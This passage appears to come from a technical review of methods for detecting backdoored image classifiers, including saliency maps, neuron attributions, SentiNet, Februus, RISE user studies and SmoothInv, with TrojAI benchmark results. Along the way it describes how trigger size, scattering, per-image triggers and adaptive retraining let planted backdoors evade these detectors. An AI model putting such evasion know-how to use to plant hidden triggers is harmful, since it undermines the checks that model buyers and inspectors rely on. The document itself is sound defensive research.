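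These results are impressive, but two clean models are too few to estimate the false alarm rate. If a clean classifier's scores followed a normal distribution and the index counted standard deviations, at least one of 43 classes would pass the threshold of 2 about 63% of the time. With 1,000 classes, a false alarm would be nearly certain. A threshold of 3 would still have caught all 24 poisoned models and would cut the rate for 43 classes to about 6%, so the problem looks fixable for small classifiers. The weights in the sum are also a worry, because Huang and colleagues gave persistence ten times as much weight for traffic signs as for digits, and an inspector wouldn't know which weights to use for an unfamiliar classifier.

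Most of the signal seems to come from comparing maps across photos. On one sign classifier, the combined score gave an index of 4.03, while sparseness alone (1.73) and smoothness alone (1.36) missed the target class. Persistence across photos found it alone, but also flagged two classes that were not targets. A person who looks at maps one at a time could easily overlook this persistence. It probably also depends on the trigger having a fixed position, as the patches on the traffic signs did. If the attacker had trained the trigger to work anywhere, the maps would have no particular location in common.

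### Synthesising a picture for a class

Another way around the missing trigger is to build a picture that pushes the classifier towards a chosen class. Akhtar and Jalwana (2023), in *Rethinking interpretation*, do this with what they call input-agnostic saliency maps. They start from a black picture ν and adjust it to reduce

E_x[ loss(x − ν, c) ], subject to ‖ν‖₂ ≤ 30

Here x is a randomly chosen image, and the loss is small when the classifier gives x − ν the label c. The limit on the size of ν prevents a few extreme pixels from producing that label by themselves. Each of 650 steps averages the gradient over 128 images, and a clean-up stage then removes noise. The whole process runs twice. Since ν has to work on many images, it can't depend on the details of any one of them. A trigger also works on many images, so the search should tend to find it.

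Akhtar and Jalwana poisoned three VGG-16 networks with visible triggers and made maps for the target classes. The maps contained recognisable traces of the triggers. One model classified images with a Nike logo as "castle", and the logo's shape appeared in the maps for that class.

This demonstration is encouraging, but the method has not been tested as a detector. The researchers judged the maps by eye and already knew the target class and the trigger. They reported no detection rate and did not test invisible triggers. Each VGG-16 map took about 19 minutes on a fast graphics card, so checking all 1,000 ImageNet classes would take about 13 days. The method is also closer to trigger reconstruction than to RISE, because it produces a pattern that changes the classifier's answer rather than a score for each part of a photo.

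Pilipenko, Nutfullin and colleagues, in *TrojanInterpret*, also synthesise images, but leave the judgement to software. They start from ordinary images and change one copy of each to make a class more likely:

x* = argmax over x of [ log p(c|x) − λ‖x‖² ]

The second term discourages extreme pixel values. The researchers change another copy in the opposite direction, then add random patches and random whole-image noise to all the images to stand in for the unknown trigger. For each classifier, they compute gradient maps of these images and count how often each saliency value occurs, with separate counts for the highest values. They train a second classifier on these histograms to identify poisoned models. When they used triggered images without the synthesis step, the differences between models were too small to be useful.

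They tested the method on networks from the Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2022 competition whose organisers had made the poisoning harder to detect. It averaged 96% accuracy and an AUROC of 84% against noise blended into the whole image, but only 62% and 57% against patches, which is close to guessing. Most saliency-based methods are better at detecting patches than blended noise. This one probably differs because its histogram records how large the saliency values are but not where they lie. A blended trigger can shift the values of many pixels, while a patch affects too few to change the histogram much.

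The figures reported for blended triggers are hard to reconcile, though. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos, the accuracy is 98% but the AUROC is 80%. The competition had two clean models for each one with a blended trigger, and at that ratio, 98% accuracy implies an AUROC of at least 94%. Either the two figures come from different sets of models or one is wrong. The method also needs many labelled models poisoned in similar ways, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar attack.

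### Scoring neurons instead of pixels

Sikka, Sur and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions*, check every class too, but they score the neurons in the network's last hidden layer. The score of neuron z for class k is its average importance over n ordinary images:

α_k(z) = (1/n) · Σ_i Attr(x_i, k, z)

Attr is an attribution method such as integrated gradients. The scores are "counterfactual" because k is usually not the class that the network predicts. The method relies on the observation that, in poisoned networks, neurons that respond to the trigger often respond to ordinary features too. These neurons can therefore get high scores for the target class even when no image contains the trigger.

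The software then tests these scores by raising the activity of the top-ranked neurons, a few at a time, to twice the highest level in the layer and measuring accuracy on ordinary images. In a poisoned classifier, the first few neurons for "tench" may be enough to set off the planted behaviour, so accuracy collapses more quickly than in a clean one. A second network uses the accuracy curves for all classes to classify the model as poisoned or clean. It can handle any number of classes, but needs hundreds of labelled models for training.

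Sikka and colleagues tested the method on digit classifiers and on three rounds of models from TrojAI, the US intelligence research programme. Round 2 is the NIST collection of traffic-sign classifiers described earlier. The experiment with people and RISE used models from an earlier batch, round 0.

| Collection | Models | AUROC, counterfactual attributions | AUROC, Neural Cleanse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
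| Digits | 810 | 95% | 70% |
| TrojAI round 1 | 1,000 | 89% | 50% |
| TrojAI round 2 | 1,104 | 75% | 63% |
| TrojAI round 3 | 1,008 | 72% | 61% |

Round 1 had only patch triggers, three network designs and five classes per model. Round 2 added photo filter triggers, 20 more designs and up to 25 classes, and the AUROC fell by 14 percentage points. In a breakdown of round 2, a variant of the method reached 83% on patches and 65% on filters. The number of classes the trigger affected mattered even more, with an AUROC of 95% when the trigger worked on every class and 55% when it worked on only one. The AUROC was also 62% for models with triggers on less than 29% of their training images, compared with 78% for the rest, and many attacks need triggers on a far smaller share.

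Much detector research, including the tests of NeuronInspect, uses triggers that work on every class. The 55% figure suggests that good results on such triggers may not carry over to more selective ones.

### Moving the suspicious region to other images

If the inspector has a triggered image, software can check whether the region a saliency map highlights caused the classifier's answer. *SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) cuts out the region, pastes it onto other images, and checks whether the classifier gives them the same answer.

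1. Make a Grad-CAM map for the predicted class and keep everything above 15% of its maximum.
2. Classify separate segments of the image to find other classes that may be present, and subtract the regions that matter for those classes. This helps to separate a trigger from, say, the face behind it.
3. Paste the remaining region onto 100 trusted ordinary images and count how many change to the suspicious answer.
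4. Replace the pasted region with random noise of the same shape and record the classifier's average confidence.
5. Flag the image if the two numbers lie clearly outside the range for ordinary images.

The noise controls for how much of each photo is covered. A large picture of a tractor might change many answers to "tractor" just by covering whatever was in the other photos. Noise of the same shape would cover just as much, so the classifier's confidence would drop. A small yellow square might change the answer to "tench" on 97 of 100 photos, while a square of noise should leave the classifier confident about nearly all of them.

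A saliency map only suggests which region caused the classifier's answer, but pasting that region onto other images can test whether it did. In the X-ray study by Adebayo and colleagues, for example, pasting the hospital tag onto other images would have shown that it had little effect on the clean models, even though their maps tended to highlight it. Likewise, if the map for the harvester photo marks the hay, pasting hay onto other photos will rarely produce "tench". The detector would miss the trigger but would not mistake the hay for it.

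The test can use a region from any saliency method, so RISE could propose one, though more slowly than Grad-CAM. SentiNet took about 2.5 seconds per image, most of it dividing the image into segments.

Chou and colleagues tested the detector on two tampered networks and a clean one. For the clean network they used an adversarial patch, a pattern that an attacker computes to fool a network without tampering with it.

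| Classifier and attack | Attacks caught | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Face recogniser with a planted square trigger | 99.2% | 0.3% |
| Road-sign detector with a flower trigger | 85.0% | 13.1% |
| Clean ImageNet classifier with an adversarial patch | 98.5% | 4.8% |
| The same classifier with a printed patch in a video | 93.7% | 9.8% |

Chou and colleagues attribute the weaker result on road signs to that network's coarser Grad-CAM maps, which included irrelevant parts of the image in the pasted region. Even the best result, one false alarm in 400 ordinary images, would mean about 2,500 false alarms per million.

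The last two rows also limit what the inspector can conclude from an alarm. An alarm means that a region of the image can control the classifier's answer, but this can happen with a clean classifier too. The detector does give the inspector a cut-out of the suspected trigger, which makes further investigation much easier.

### Removing the region and repainting it

A self-driving car can't just reject a suspicious picture of a stop sign, because it still has to decide whether to stop. *Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) is therefore designed to disable triggers without first deciding whether an image contains one. It makes a Grad-CAM map of every incoming image and removes the region where the map exceeds a threshold. A second network then fills the gap, and the original classifier labels the result. The second network learns from ordinary images with random holes, so it needs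 no labels or examples of the trigger.

A threshold that removes more of the image is more likely to remove the whole trigger, but it may also remove the object that the classifier should recognise. Doan and colleagues chose the threshold that removed as much as possible while lowering accuracy on ordinary test images by less than two percentage points. The removed area has to be repainted, because leaving it blank could lower accuracy by as much as ten points.

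| Images | Attack success rate before | Attack success rate after | Accuracy on ordinary images before | Accuracy on ordinary images after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 photos | 100% | 0.25% | 90.8% | 90.2% |
| German traffic signs | 100% | 0% | 96.8% | 95.1% |
| Belgian traffic signs | 100% | 0.12% | 97.0% | 95.6% |
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 91.9% | 91.8% |

The classifiers also correctly labelled 90% to 97% of the repaired images that had contained a trigger. On traffic signs, they did slightly better on these than on repaired ordinary images. When there is no trigger, Grad-CAM presumably marks part of the sign itself, so repainting removes some of the evidence for the correct label.

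Grad-CAM works well here despite its low recovering rates in the tests by Lin and colleagues. Their boxes followed the edges in the map, whereas the threshold in Februus is set to remove as much of the image as possible without making the classifier much less accurate. Because Februus can repaint a large area, it needs only a rough location for the trigger. This is probably not the only reason for the different results, since the networks and images also differed.

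The defence was weaker against a trigger that worked for only 50 of the 170 people in a face recogniser. It cut the attack success rate from 98% to 15%, and cutting it further would have reduced accuracy. Still, SentiNet's test would be even less effective against such a trigger, because the trigger might have no effect on most of the images it is added to.

### Large, scattered and changing triggers

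Both image-level detectors assume the trigger covers a modest part of the image. Chou and colleagues found that when patches covered more than about 35% of the image, an attack could succeed 90% of the time and still go undetected. A region that large hides most of the photo beneath it, so the noise control no longer distinguishes a trigger from a large ordinary object. Doan and colleagues report good results with triggers covering up to 25% of the image. With larger triggers, the repainting network would have less of the original photo to work from.

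Scattered triggers are harder to detect when the classifier needs all of the pieces. If it needs four separate pieces, pasting one of them onto other photos won't change how the classifier labels them. When Chou and colleagues put two complete adversarial patches in an image, the map covered both in 97.4% of cases, but either patch could have worked alone.

A trigger that covers the whole image leaves no region to move or repaint, so the model-level detectors are the better option. NeuronInspect flagged a classifier whose trigger was a faint picture covering the whole image, but its index of 2.24 was barely above the threshold. Counterfactual attributions did only somewhat better than chance on photo filters, while the histogram method did well on blended noise and badly on patches. An inspector who doesn't know the type of trigger could run all three, but this would produce more false alarms.

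Some attacks generate a different trigger for each image. Abbasi and colleagues conclude that many established defences work against patches reused across images but struggle with these changing triggers, and the problem also affects methods that don't use saliency maps. An attacker can also make a classifier's maps misleading, as Chou and colleagues found with Grad-CAM.

### Comparison with weight analysis and trigger reconstruction

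The TrojAI programme provides the best evidence on how attribution compares with other approaches. Reese and colleagues call trigger reconstruction arguably the most successful method in its competitions, especially as the models grew larger. These detectors reconstruct a possible trigger and judge from its size, shape and effect whether someone planted it. On withheld models from rounds 2 and 3, the best of them reached an AUROC of 91% and 92%. Counterfactual attributions had reached 75% and 72%. The test models differed, so this large gap is approximate. A team from SRI International, where Sikka and colleagues worked, reached 88% and 91% with trigger reconstruction.

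Weight analysis is much faster. One version adds up the final-layer weights for each class, because a trigger that works on any image tends to make the target class's total unusually large. Like NeuronInspect, it compares classes, but it uses the weights directly. According to Reese and colleagues, weight analysis works best on small models when the inspector has clean and poisoned examples to compare, and becomes much less effective on large networks. It also gives only a probability of poisoning, while reconstruction produces a pattern that the inspector can examine and test. Reese and colleagues suggest screening models with weight analysis and using reconstruction to check the suspicious ones.

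Attribution-based detectors did very well in some TrojAI tasks that didn't involve photos. One that used gradients and integrated gradients reached an AUROC of up to 99% on programs that recognise malicious PDF files. Another reached 99% on agents that navigate a simple grid world, and 98% when the layout varied. This is probably because each input to these models has a fixed meaning, so a detector can compare its importance directly across models, whereas a pixel might show a road sign in one photo and the sky in the next. Reese and colleagues warn that results with integrated gradients depend heavily on the choice of reference input, and that attribution may not suit tasks such as finding objects in a scene.

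Trigger reconstruction takes a lot of computation and works best when the trigger is small and consistent. It can also raise false alarms by finding accidental weaknesses in clean classifiers. One of the programme's teams reduced these false alarms by checking whether a reconstructed pattern contained only the normal differences between two classes, such as the different nose shapes of two faces.

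Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet remove planted behaviour completely and be certain that a model is clean. An organisation that discovers a poisoned classifier may therefore do better to replace it than to repair it. If it must keep the classifier running in the meantime, a filter such as Februus could reduce the risk from patch triggers.

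## The study in which people used RISE maps to spot poisoned classifiers

In what seems to be the only experiment to test this, people who looked at RISE maps of ordinary images did about as well as guessing. Sun and colleagues asked five people to sort 50 classifiers into poisoned and clean using these maps, and 52% of their answers were right. Two other groups of five, who looked at artificially altered images and could test patches on the classifiers, were right 89% and 68% of the time. This suggests that looking at RISE maps of ordinary images is a poor way to find poisoning. It is much weaker evidence against RISE itself, because the ordinary images didn't contain the trigger and the groups differed in several ways.

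The experiment is a small part of *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*, which Sun and colleagues presented at a machine-learning workshop in 2021. Their main argument is that anyone with access to a poisoned classifier can find other patches that trigger the planted behaviour, so the attacker can't keep it to themselves. They ran the user study to show that their own tool makes poisoning easy to spot, and used RISE as the baseline.

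### What each group saw

The 15 participants had a computing background and basic knowledge of machine learning. Each first saw ten example classifiers labelled as poisoned or clean, then judged 50 more, so each group of five made 250 judgements.

| Group | Pictures | Could test patches | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RISE | RISE maps of ordinary images | No | 52% |
| Altered images without smoothing | Images altered to change the classifier's answer | Yes | 68% |
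| Altered images with smoothing | The same, but made with a smoothed version of the classifier | Yes | 89% |

To make the altered images, software starts from an ordinary image and adjusts its pixels to push the classifier towards another answer. With a normal network, the adjustments tend to look like random noise. A smoothed classifier averages the network's outputs over many noisy copies of the image:

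G(x) = (1/N) · Σ_i F(D(x + δ_i))

Here F gives the network's probabilities, δ_i is random noise, and D is a second network that removes most of the noise. Scattered pixel changes have little effect on this average, so the software has to add something larger and more visible. If the classifier is poisoned, the addition may be a blotch in the colour of the trigger.

The participants looked for suspicious colours or shapes in these images, turned them into patches, and checked whether the patches changed the classifier's answers on other images. *Explainable poisoned classifier identification*, a page from XAITK, an online toolkit of explanation software, offers the tool both for finding out whether a classifier is poisoned and for analysing one already known to be poisoned.

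Sun and colleagues also measured how often the participants' patches worked on poisoned and on clean classifiers. A patch can change a clean classifier's prediction too, for instance by covering the symbol on a traffic sign, so a participant who treated every changed prediction as proof of poisoning would wrongly label many clean classifiers as poisoned.

### The classifiers they judged

Sun and colleagues drew the 50 classifiers at random from round 0 of the TrojAI programme. NIST's *Round 0 (Dry Run)* describes 200 classifiers, half of them poisoned, that sort made-up traffic signs into five classes. The signs appear against photographs of roads. Each classifier uses one of three network designs (ResNet50, Inception-v3 or DenseNet-121) and comes with 100 example images per class.

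Someone who tosses a coin for each classifier will be right 50% of the time on average, whatever the sample. Always giving the same answer makes the score depend on how many classifiers in the sample are poisoned. Half of this collection is poisoned, so a random draw of 50 will usually contain between 19 and 31 poisoned classifiers, and someone who always answers "poisoned" would then score between 38% and 62%.

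A milder habit of this kind could explain the RISE group's score. Suppose 28 of the 50 classifiers were poisoned and the participants learned nothing from the maps, but answered "poisoned" 70% of the time because they expected to find something wrong. They would be right on 0.56 × 0.7 + 0.44 × 0.3 = 52% of the models.

The triggers were probably coloured polygons on the signs. NIST used the same process to generate the data for round 1, and its *image-classification-jun2020* describes the triggers in that round as single-colour polygons with 3 to 12 sides. They covered about 6% or 20% of the sign. These triggers should suit a tool that helps people find suspicious colours, since the participant has to recover little more than one colour and a rough position.

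Round 0 was a trial run of lower quality than later rounds. Its classifiers are not guaranteed to be at least 99% accurate, and Reese and colleagues explain that a badly trained classifier can look like a poisoned one. If a clean model often mistakes one sign for another, a patch may seem to cause errors that the model would have made anyway. All three groups faced this problem, but it may have lowered scores most in the groups that tested patches, since they saw the classifier's answers change.

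The official catalogue entry, NIST's *Challenge Round 0 (Dry Run) Test Dataset* (2020), goes further and advises against using the dataset for any research. Its description was last updated in July 2022, so the warning may have been added after the experiment.

A few classifiers could also have had the wrong label. In round 1, a software bug caused four of the 1,000 training models and two of the 100 test models to be labelled "poisoned" although they had no trigger. NIST lists no such error for round 0. If the same bug affected round 0 at a similar rate, the sample of 50 would most likely contain no mislabelled model, and one mislabelled model could change a group's accuracy by at most two percentage points.

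### The reason for choosing RISE

Sun and colleagues chose RISE because it had outperformed Grad-CAM and LIME in earlier tests. Petsiuk and colleagues ran those tests on normal classifiers and ordinary photos, and for ImageNet they mapped only the class to which the network gave the highest probability.

The participants had a different task. A poisoned classifier that has learned its normal task well recognises an ordinary stop sign by much the same features as a clean classifier does. A more accurate saliency method would therefore only show more clearly that nothing was wrong with the classifier's answer for that sign.

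RISE was still a reasonable baseline in 2020 because it was widely used, had good published scores, and works on all three network designs without adjustment. But a stronger baseline for this task would have been a method that can respond to a trigger that isn't in the image. NeuronInspect, the detector based on gradient maps, had already done this with traffic-sign classifiers in 2019, though it relied on software to compare the maps.

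### How precise the 52% figure is

At 52%, the RISE group gave 130 correct answers out of 250. Five people tossing coins would do at least this well about 28% of the time, so the score is no evidence that the maps helped. It doesn't quite prove that they were useless either. If the 250 judgements were independent, the standard error would be

√(0.52 × 0.48 / 250) = 0.032

and the 95% confidence interval would run from 46% to 58%. The same calculation gives 62% to 74% for the group without smoothing and 85% to 93% for the group with it.

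The real uncertainty is larger because the judgements were not independent. The five people in each group judged the same classifiers, and a misleading map may have misled all of them. In the extreme case where they always agreed, the 250 judgements would be no more informative than 50, and the RISE group's interval would widen to 38–66%.

People also differ in skill, and five is a small sample. Even if all five were equally skilled, chance would give their scores a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. If the actual standard deviation was 10 points, treating each person's score as a single measurement gives an interval from 40% to 64%. Sun and colleagues report only group averages, so nobody else can calculate the correct interval. One participant may have done well with the maps while the others guessed.

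If individual scores vary equally in every group, the 37-point gap between the RISE group and the best group would remain statistically significant unless the standard deviation was above about 25 points, which seems very unlikely with scores averaging 89%. The 16-point gap between the RISE group and the group without smoothing would stop being significant at a standard deviation of about 11 points. The full tool's advantage over the RISE maps is therefore probably real, but the advantage of the tool without smoothing is less certain.

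A larger experiment could settle this at modest cost. With a standard deviation of 10 points, 18 people per group would narrow the confidence interval to about five points either side of the average. Giving each person a different random set of classifiers would also keep a few unusual classifiers from affecting the whole group's results. Casper and colleagues' user study of a related task had 100 people for each set of pictures.

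### Misses and false alarms

Accuracy counts missed poisoned classifiers and wrongly flagged clean ones together, and the published results don't separate them. With 25 poisoned and 25 clean classifiers, someone who flags 2 poisoned ones and 1 clean one is right 52% of the time, and so is someone who flags 24 poisoned ones and 23 clean ones. Neither person can usefully tell the models apart, but the first labels nearly all of them clean and the second labels nearly all of them poisoned.

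The distinction matters more for the best group, whose members made five or six errors each on average. If all of these were misses, they found 78% of the poisoned classifiers and raised no false alarms. If all were false alarms, they found every poisoned classifier but also flagged 22% of the clean ones. A buyer checking 1,000 classifiers, ten of them poisoned, would find about eight of the ten with no false alarms in the first case, and all ten along with more than 200 false alarms in the second.

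The TrojAI programme had a similar problem when it scored software detectors. It first judged them by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, and teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities instead of improving their detectors. Reese and colleagues explain that the programme later made AUROC its main metric because AUROC measures how well a detector separates poisoned from clean models, regardless of how its probabilities are calibrated.

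The user study could have used the same measure if it had asked participants how sure they were of each answer. If the two kinds of error were equally common, and participants' suspicion was normally distributed with equal spread for poisoned and clean models, accuracies of 52%, 68% and 89% correspond to AUROCs of about 53%, 75% and 96%. The automatic detector of Sikka and colleagues, which uses counterfactual attributions, reached 89% on round 1, whose data came from the same process. People with the full tool may have been about as good as software of the time, but the conversion depends on too many assumptions to show which was better.

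### Why the RISE group did so badly

The low score has at least four possible causes, which the experiment can only partly separate. The cleanest comparison is between the two groups that saw altered images. Both could test patches, and they differed only in whether the software had smoothed the classifier, so smoothing seems to account for their 21-point difference, apart from any difference in skill between the participants. The RISE group differed from both other groups in the pictures it saw and in what it could do with them.

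#### The images had no trigger

This is the most likely cause. RISE can't reveal a trigger that isn't in the photo, so even a perfect saliency map might have led to a score of about 50%.

The other two groups didn't have triggered images either, but their software could add things to an image. It could change an ordinary photo of a sign to look more like another class to the classifier, and this might produce something like the trigger. Their results show that people can spot poisoning from ordinary images, provided the method changes the images in this way.

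The direct test would be to give people RISE maps of triggered images. The triggers in round 0 probably suit RISE quite well. In the worked example, RISE did best when the trigger filled one cell, and one polygon trigger from a later TrojAI round covered 1,126 pixels, about the area of a single RISE cell.

People shown triggered images could spot a poisoned classifier without any map. If a stop sign has a purple polygon on it and the classifier labels it as something else, most people will suspect the polygon. To measure what RISE adds, the experiment would need to compare people who saw the maps with a second group that saw the same images and the classifier's answers, but no maps. The maps might add little here, because the trigger is on the sign, where people expect a map to be bright.

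#### The group could only look

Someone who suspects a patch can test it on other images and drop the idea if nothing happens, but the RISE group could not do this. The ability to test ideas could explain some of the 16-point gap between the RISE group and the group without smoothing, particularly if the unsmoothed altered images looked mostly like noise. In that case, participants may have learned more from their own tests than from the images they were shown.

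Two extra groups, one with RISE maps and the patch-testing tool and one with the tool alone, would show how much testing contributes. If both scored around 68%, the maps would have added nothing and testing would explain most of the gap. Another experiment, in which people see the smoothed altered images but can't test patches, would show how much of the 89% came from the images alone. This matters in practice because an inspector can look through a folder of images much faster than they can build and test patches for every model.

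#### RISE was the wrong method, or explained the wrong class

Another saliency method might have done better with the same images. Researchers could test this by replacing the RISE maps with Grad-CAM or gradient maps and keeping everything else the same. NeuronInspect's results suggest that gradient maps are the more promising choice.

The choice of class may be just as important, and Sun and colleagues don't report which class the maps explained. Maps for the predicted class, the obvious choice, would mostly show the sign for poisoned and clean models alike. In Huang and colleagues' gradient heatmaps for a poisoned traffic-sign classifier, the target class, number 20, looked different from the other classes even on ordinary images. Round 0 has only five classes, so a participant could compare all five maps of a photo side by side. It's doubtful that RISE maps would show such a difference,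 but it would be easy to check.

To check whether the maps contained any usable information, researchers could also train software to tell poisoned from clean models by their maps, as Cardozo and colleagues did, using the 1,000 labelled classifiers of round 1. Computing ten RISE maps per classifier would take about two hours in total at the 0.67 seconds per map that Nishankar and colleagues measured. If the software also scored about 50% on new models, the maps would probably be at fault. A score well above that would mean that people had overlooked something in the maps.

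#### The participants had too little practice

Ten examples are very few for learning how a poisoned model's RISE maps differ from a clean model's, if they differ at all. If the examples were split evenly between poisoned and clean models and among the three network designs, a participant would have seen, on average, fewer than two clean examples of each design. Denain and Steinhardt gave their software 12 clean models of the same design for comparison, and Grad-CAM still missed half of the poisoned models.

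Ten examples were evidently enough for the group with smoothed images. Lack of practice could still explain the RISE group's scores, because a coloured blotch on a sign is much easier to learn than a faint difference between heatmaps. Giving participants more labelled examples, with feedback after each answer, would show whether it does. If their scores stayed at 50% after a hundred examples, a hundred more would be unlikely to help.

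Researchers who want to know whether RISE can help people should first compare how people do on triggered images with and without maps, because those are the images where RISE could plausibly help. They should then study the group with both RISE maps and patch testing, which would show whether the maps give people better ideas about what to test.

### Limits to patches and a later version without people

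The 89% score applies only to patch triggers. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and XAITK's page on the tool also says it deals mostly with patches. Photo-filter triggers leave no patch for participants to cut out and test, so they would probably do much worse on them.

Two of the three researchers, Sun and Kolter, later automated the step in which a participant picked out a patch and tried it on other images. Their 2023 paper, *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers*, introduced SmoothInv, which uses a smoothed classifier to reconstruct a trigger from one ordinary image. The software builds a pattern for each class and adds it to other images. If the pattern makes the classifier assign many of them to that class, the software marks the class as the target.

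Sun and Kolter tested SmoothInv on four poisoned classifiers with very different triggers. They gave each method the target class. The table shows how often each pattern produced that class, averaged over ten starting images.

| Pattern | Polygon (TrojAI) | Square, 30 pixels wide | Nine pixels | One pixel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original trigger | 100% | 54% | 99% | 80% |
| SmoothInv | 88% | 88% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
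| Same search without smoothing | 36% | 54% | 84% | 85% |
| Neural Cleanse | 12% | 16% | 0% | 0% |

(The SmoothInv figures are for its simpler version, which leaves out the noise-removing network and did better than the version that includes it.)

In the TrojAI column, smoothing raised the success rate from 36% to 88% with no people involved. This supports the view that smoothing also caused much of the difference in the user study between the two groups that saw altered images. On this classifier, SmoothInv also put a patch of green on the sign, matching the colour and position of the real trigger.

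SmoothInv can have a high success rate without finding the trigger. For the 30-pixel square and the single pixel, its pattern worked more often than the trigger the attacker had planted, so it must have used other weaknesses of the classifier as well. The network with the square trigger also has only two classes, which makes its answer easier to switch. For each starting image, Sun and Kolter ran SmoothInv with eight settings and kept the best result, which would raise its scores somewhat. The comparison also puts the older method, Neural Cleanse, at a disadvantage, because it normally works from many images instead of one.

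Sun and Kolter also considered an attacker who knows about SmoothInv. They retrained the network with the nine-pixel trigger so that the trigger would stop working once the classifier was smoothed. This lowered the trigger's own success rate from 99% to 93%, and SmoothInv still found patterns that worked 89% of the time.

SmoothInv identified the correct target class in all four classifiers. But Sun and Kolter leave model-level detection to future work, and their results for these four poisoned models don't include a false-alarm rate for clean ones. They consider only patch triggers. They also ran no user study, so it is unknown whether people looking at SmoothInv's pictures would do better than the earlier group's 89%.

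## What other studies show about people using saliency maps to find model faults

In controlled studies, saliency maps made people slightly more suspicious of flawed classifiers and slightly better at predicting a classifier's answers, but on some tasks people did worse with maps than without them. None of the studies below showed people maps of a poisoned classifier. The closest used a classifier that relied on a planted cue.

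### Deciding whether to deploy a flawed model

After comparing maps from normal and cue-reliant models, Adebayo and colleagues ran a follow-up study of 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants looked at dog-breed classifiers and rated how likely they were to recommend deploying each one, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one randomly chosen group that a model might rely on planted cues and gave the other group no warning.

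In the control condition, participants saw only the model's predictions. In the others, they also saw SmoothGrad maps, the training images that most influenced a prediction, or scores from a method called TCAV. TCAV measures how strongly a class's output responds to a concept that the user chooses and illustrates with example pictures. These are the median ratings:

| Shown to participants | Not warned: normal model | Not warned: faulty model | Warned: normal model | Warned: faulty model |
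| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that only warned participants with TCAV scores rejected the faulty model. That is right if rejection means a rating below 3, but the SmoothGrad maps were of some use. Participants who saw them gave the faulty model a median rating one point below the normal model's, whether or not they had been warned. Participants who saw only predictions rated the faulty model as highly as the normal one or higher. The faulty model's median fell from 4 with predictions alone to 3 with SmoothGrad maps, but this drop was statistically significant only in the group without a warning.

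A rating of 3 wouldn't stop anyone from buying a classifier, though it might prompt further checks. Surprisingly, the warning didn't change how people with SmoothGrad maps rated the faulty model. The paper doesn't state explicitly whether the pictures contained the cue, which would matter a great deal for a poisoned classifier.

TCAV's success does little to help inspectors find poisoned classifiers, because they would need pictures of the trigger and so would already have to know what it was.

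An earlier experiment gives a better idea of what people base their ratings on. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. More than 80% of them had some experience with machine learning. One of the faulty models had learned from photos in which each breed always had the same background, such as a highway for pugs and snow for Great Pyrenees. The test photos had these backgrounds too, so the cue was in plain view. The mean ratings were:

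| Map | Normal model | Model that relied on the background |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain gradients | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

Participants clearly preferred the normal model when they saw maps made with plain gradients or SmoothGrad, but rated the faulty one slightly higher with integrated gradients. For all three methods, most participants noticed that the faulty model's maps did not highlight the part of the photo they expected, yet some still recommended the model.

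These are some of the best results for saliency maps in any of the studies, but the experiment had no group without maps. Someone who sees that every pug is on a highway may become suspicious without a map. A whole background is also much easier to see in a speckled gradient map than a small patch.

Participants rejected the other faulty models more firmly. One was trained on random labels, one had a reset final layer, and one was tested on breeds it had never learned. In each case, people relied mainly on the wrong breed names and seldom on the maps. A triggered image gives the same kind of clue, because its label is also wrong.

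### Recognising triggers in synthesised pictures

Casper and colleagues surveyed 1,000 people about planted triggers, but showed them synthesised pictures instead of saliency maps. For each trigger, software produced ten pictures intended to make the classifier predict the target class, and participants chose which of eight options the pictures most resembled. Each of nine groups of 100 people saw pictures from a different method, and a tenth group saw pictures from all nine.

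The 12 triggers were four patches, four natural objects and four styles. Each style redraws the whole photo in a texture such as jellybeans or wood grain. The table shows the share of correct answers for three of the methods and for all nine together.

| Method | Patches | Natural objects | Styles | All triggers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature-level adversaries | 51% | 80% | 12% | 47% |
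| Feature visualisation of the target class | 62% | 45% | 6% | 37% |
| TABOR | 20% | 9% | 27% | 18% |
| All nine methods together | 58% | 81% | 8% | 49% |
| Guessing | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Feature-level adversaries are patches made by adjusting an image generator's inner state until its output fools the classifier. Feature visualisation builds a picture that strongly activates one output of the network. TABOR refines Neural Cleanse, the trigger reconstruction method. Single methods averaged between 12% and 47%, and the combination's small lead over the best of them was not statistically significant.

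Results differed greatly between triggers, which the averages don't show. With feature visualisation, 97% of participants recognised the smiley and 1% recognised the strawberry. Someone inspecting a model for an unknown trigger can't tell whether that trigger will be easy or hard to recognise. On style triggers, people who saw pictures from all nine methods did worse than guessing, so the pictures must have looked more like the wrong options.

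Participants did well on natural-object triggers, even though these often failed to change the classifier's answer. The comparison between kinds of trigger is rough because the options were words for natural objects and pictures for the other triggers.

Multiple-choice questions can also make a method look better than it is. TABOR's pictures looked essentially like noise, but 45% of participants still correctly picked jellybeans. Casper and colleagues suspect that the noise happened to look more like the right answer than like the alternatives.

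The survey can't show whether synthesised pictures help people more than saliency maps do, because no group saw maps. Casper and colleagues tested their 16 saliency methods only by comparing the maps with the known patches. The survey task was also easier in some ways than deciding whether a classifier is poisoned. Participants knew that a trigger existed and had a short list of candidates, and the software was given the target class. Every model was poisoned, so nobody could mistake a clean model for a poisoned one.

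The 49% accuracy in this study can't be compared directly with the 52% accuracy of people who used RISE maps, because guessing would give 12.5% here and 50% in the RISE study. If participants here either recognised a trigger or guessed evenly among the eight options, 49% correct means they recognised about 42% of the triggers.

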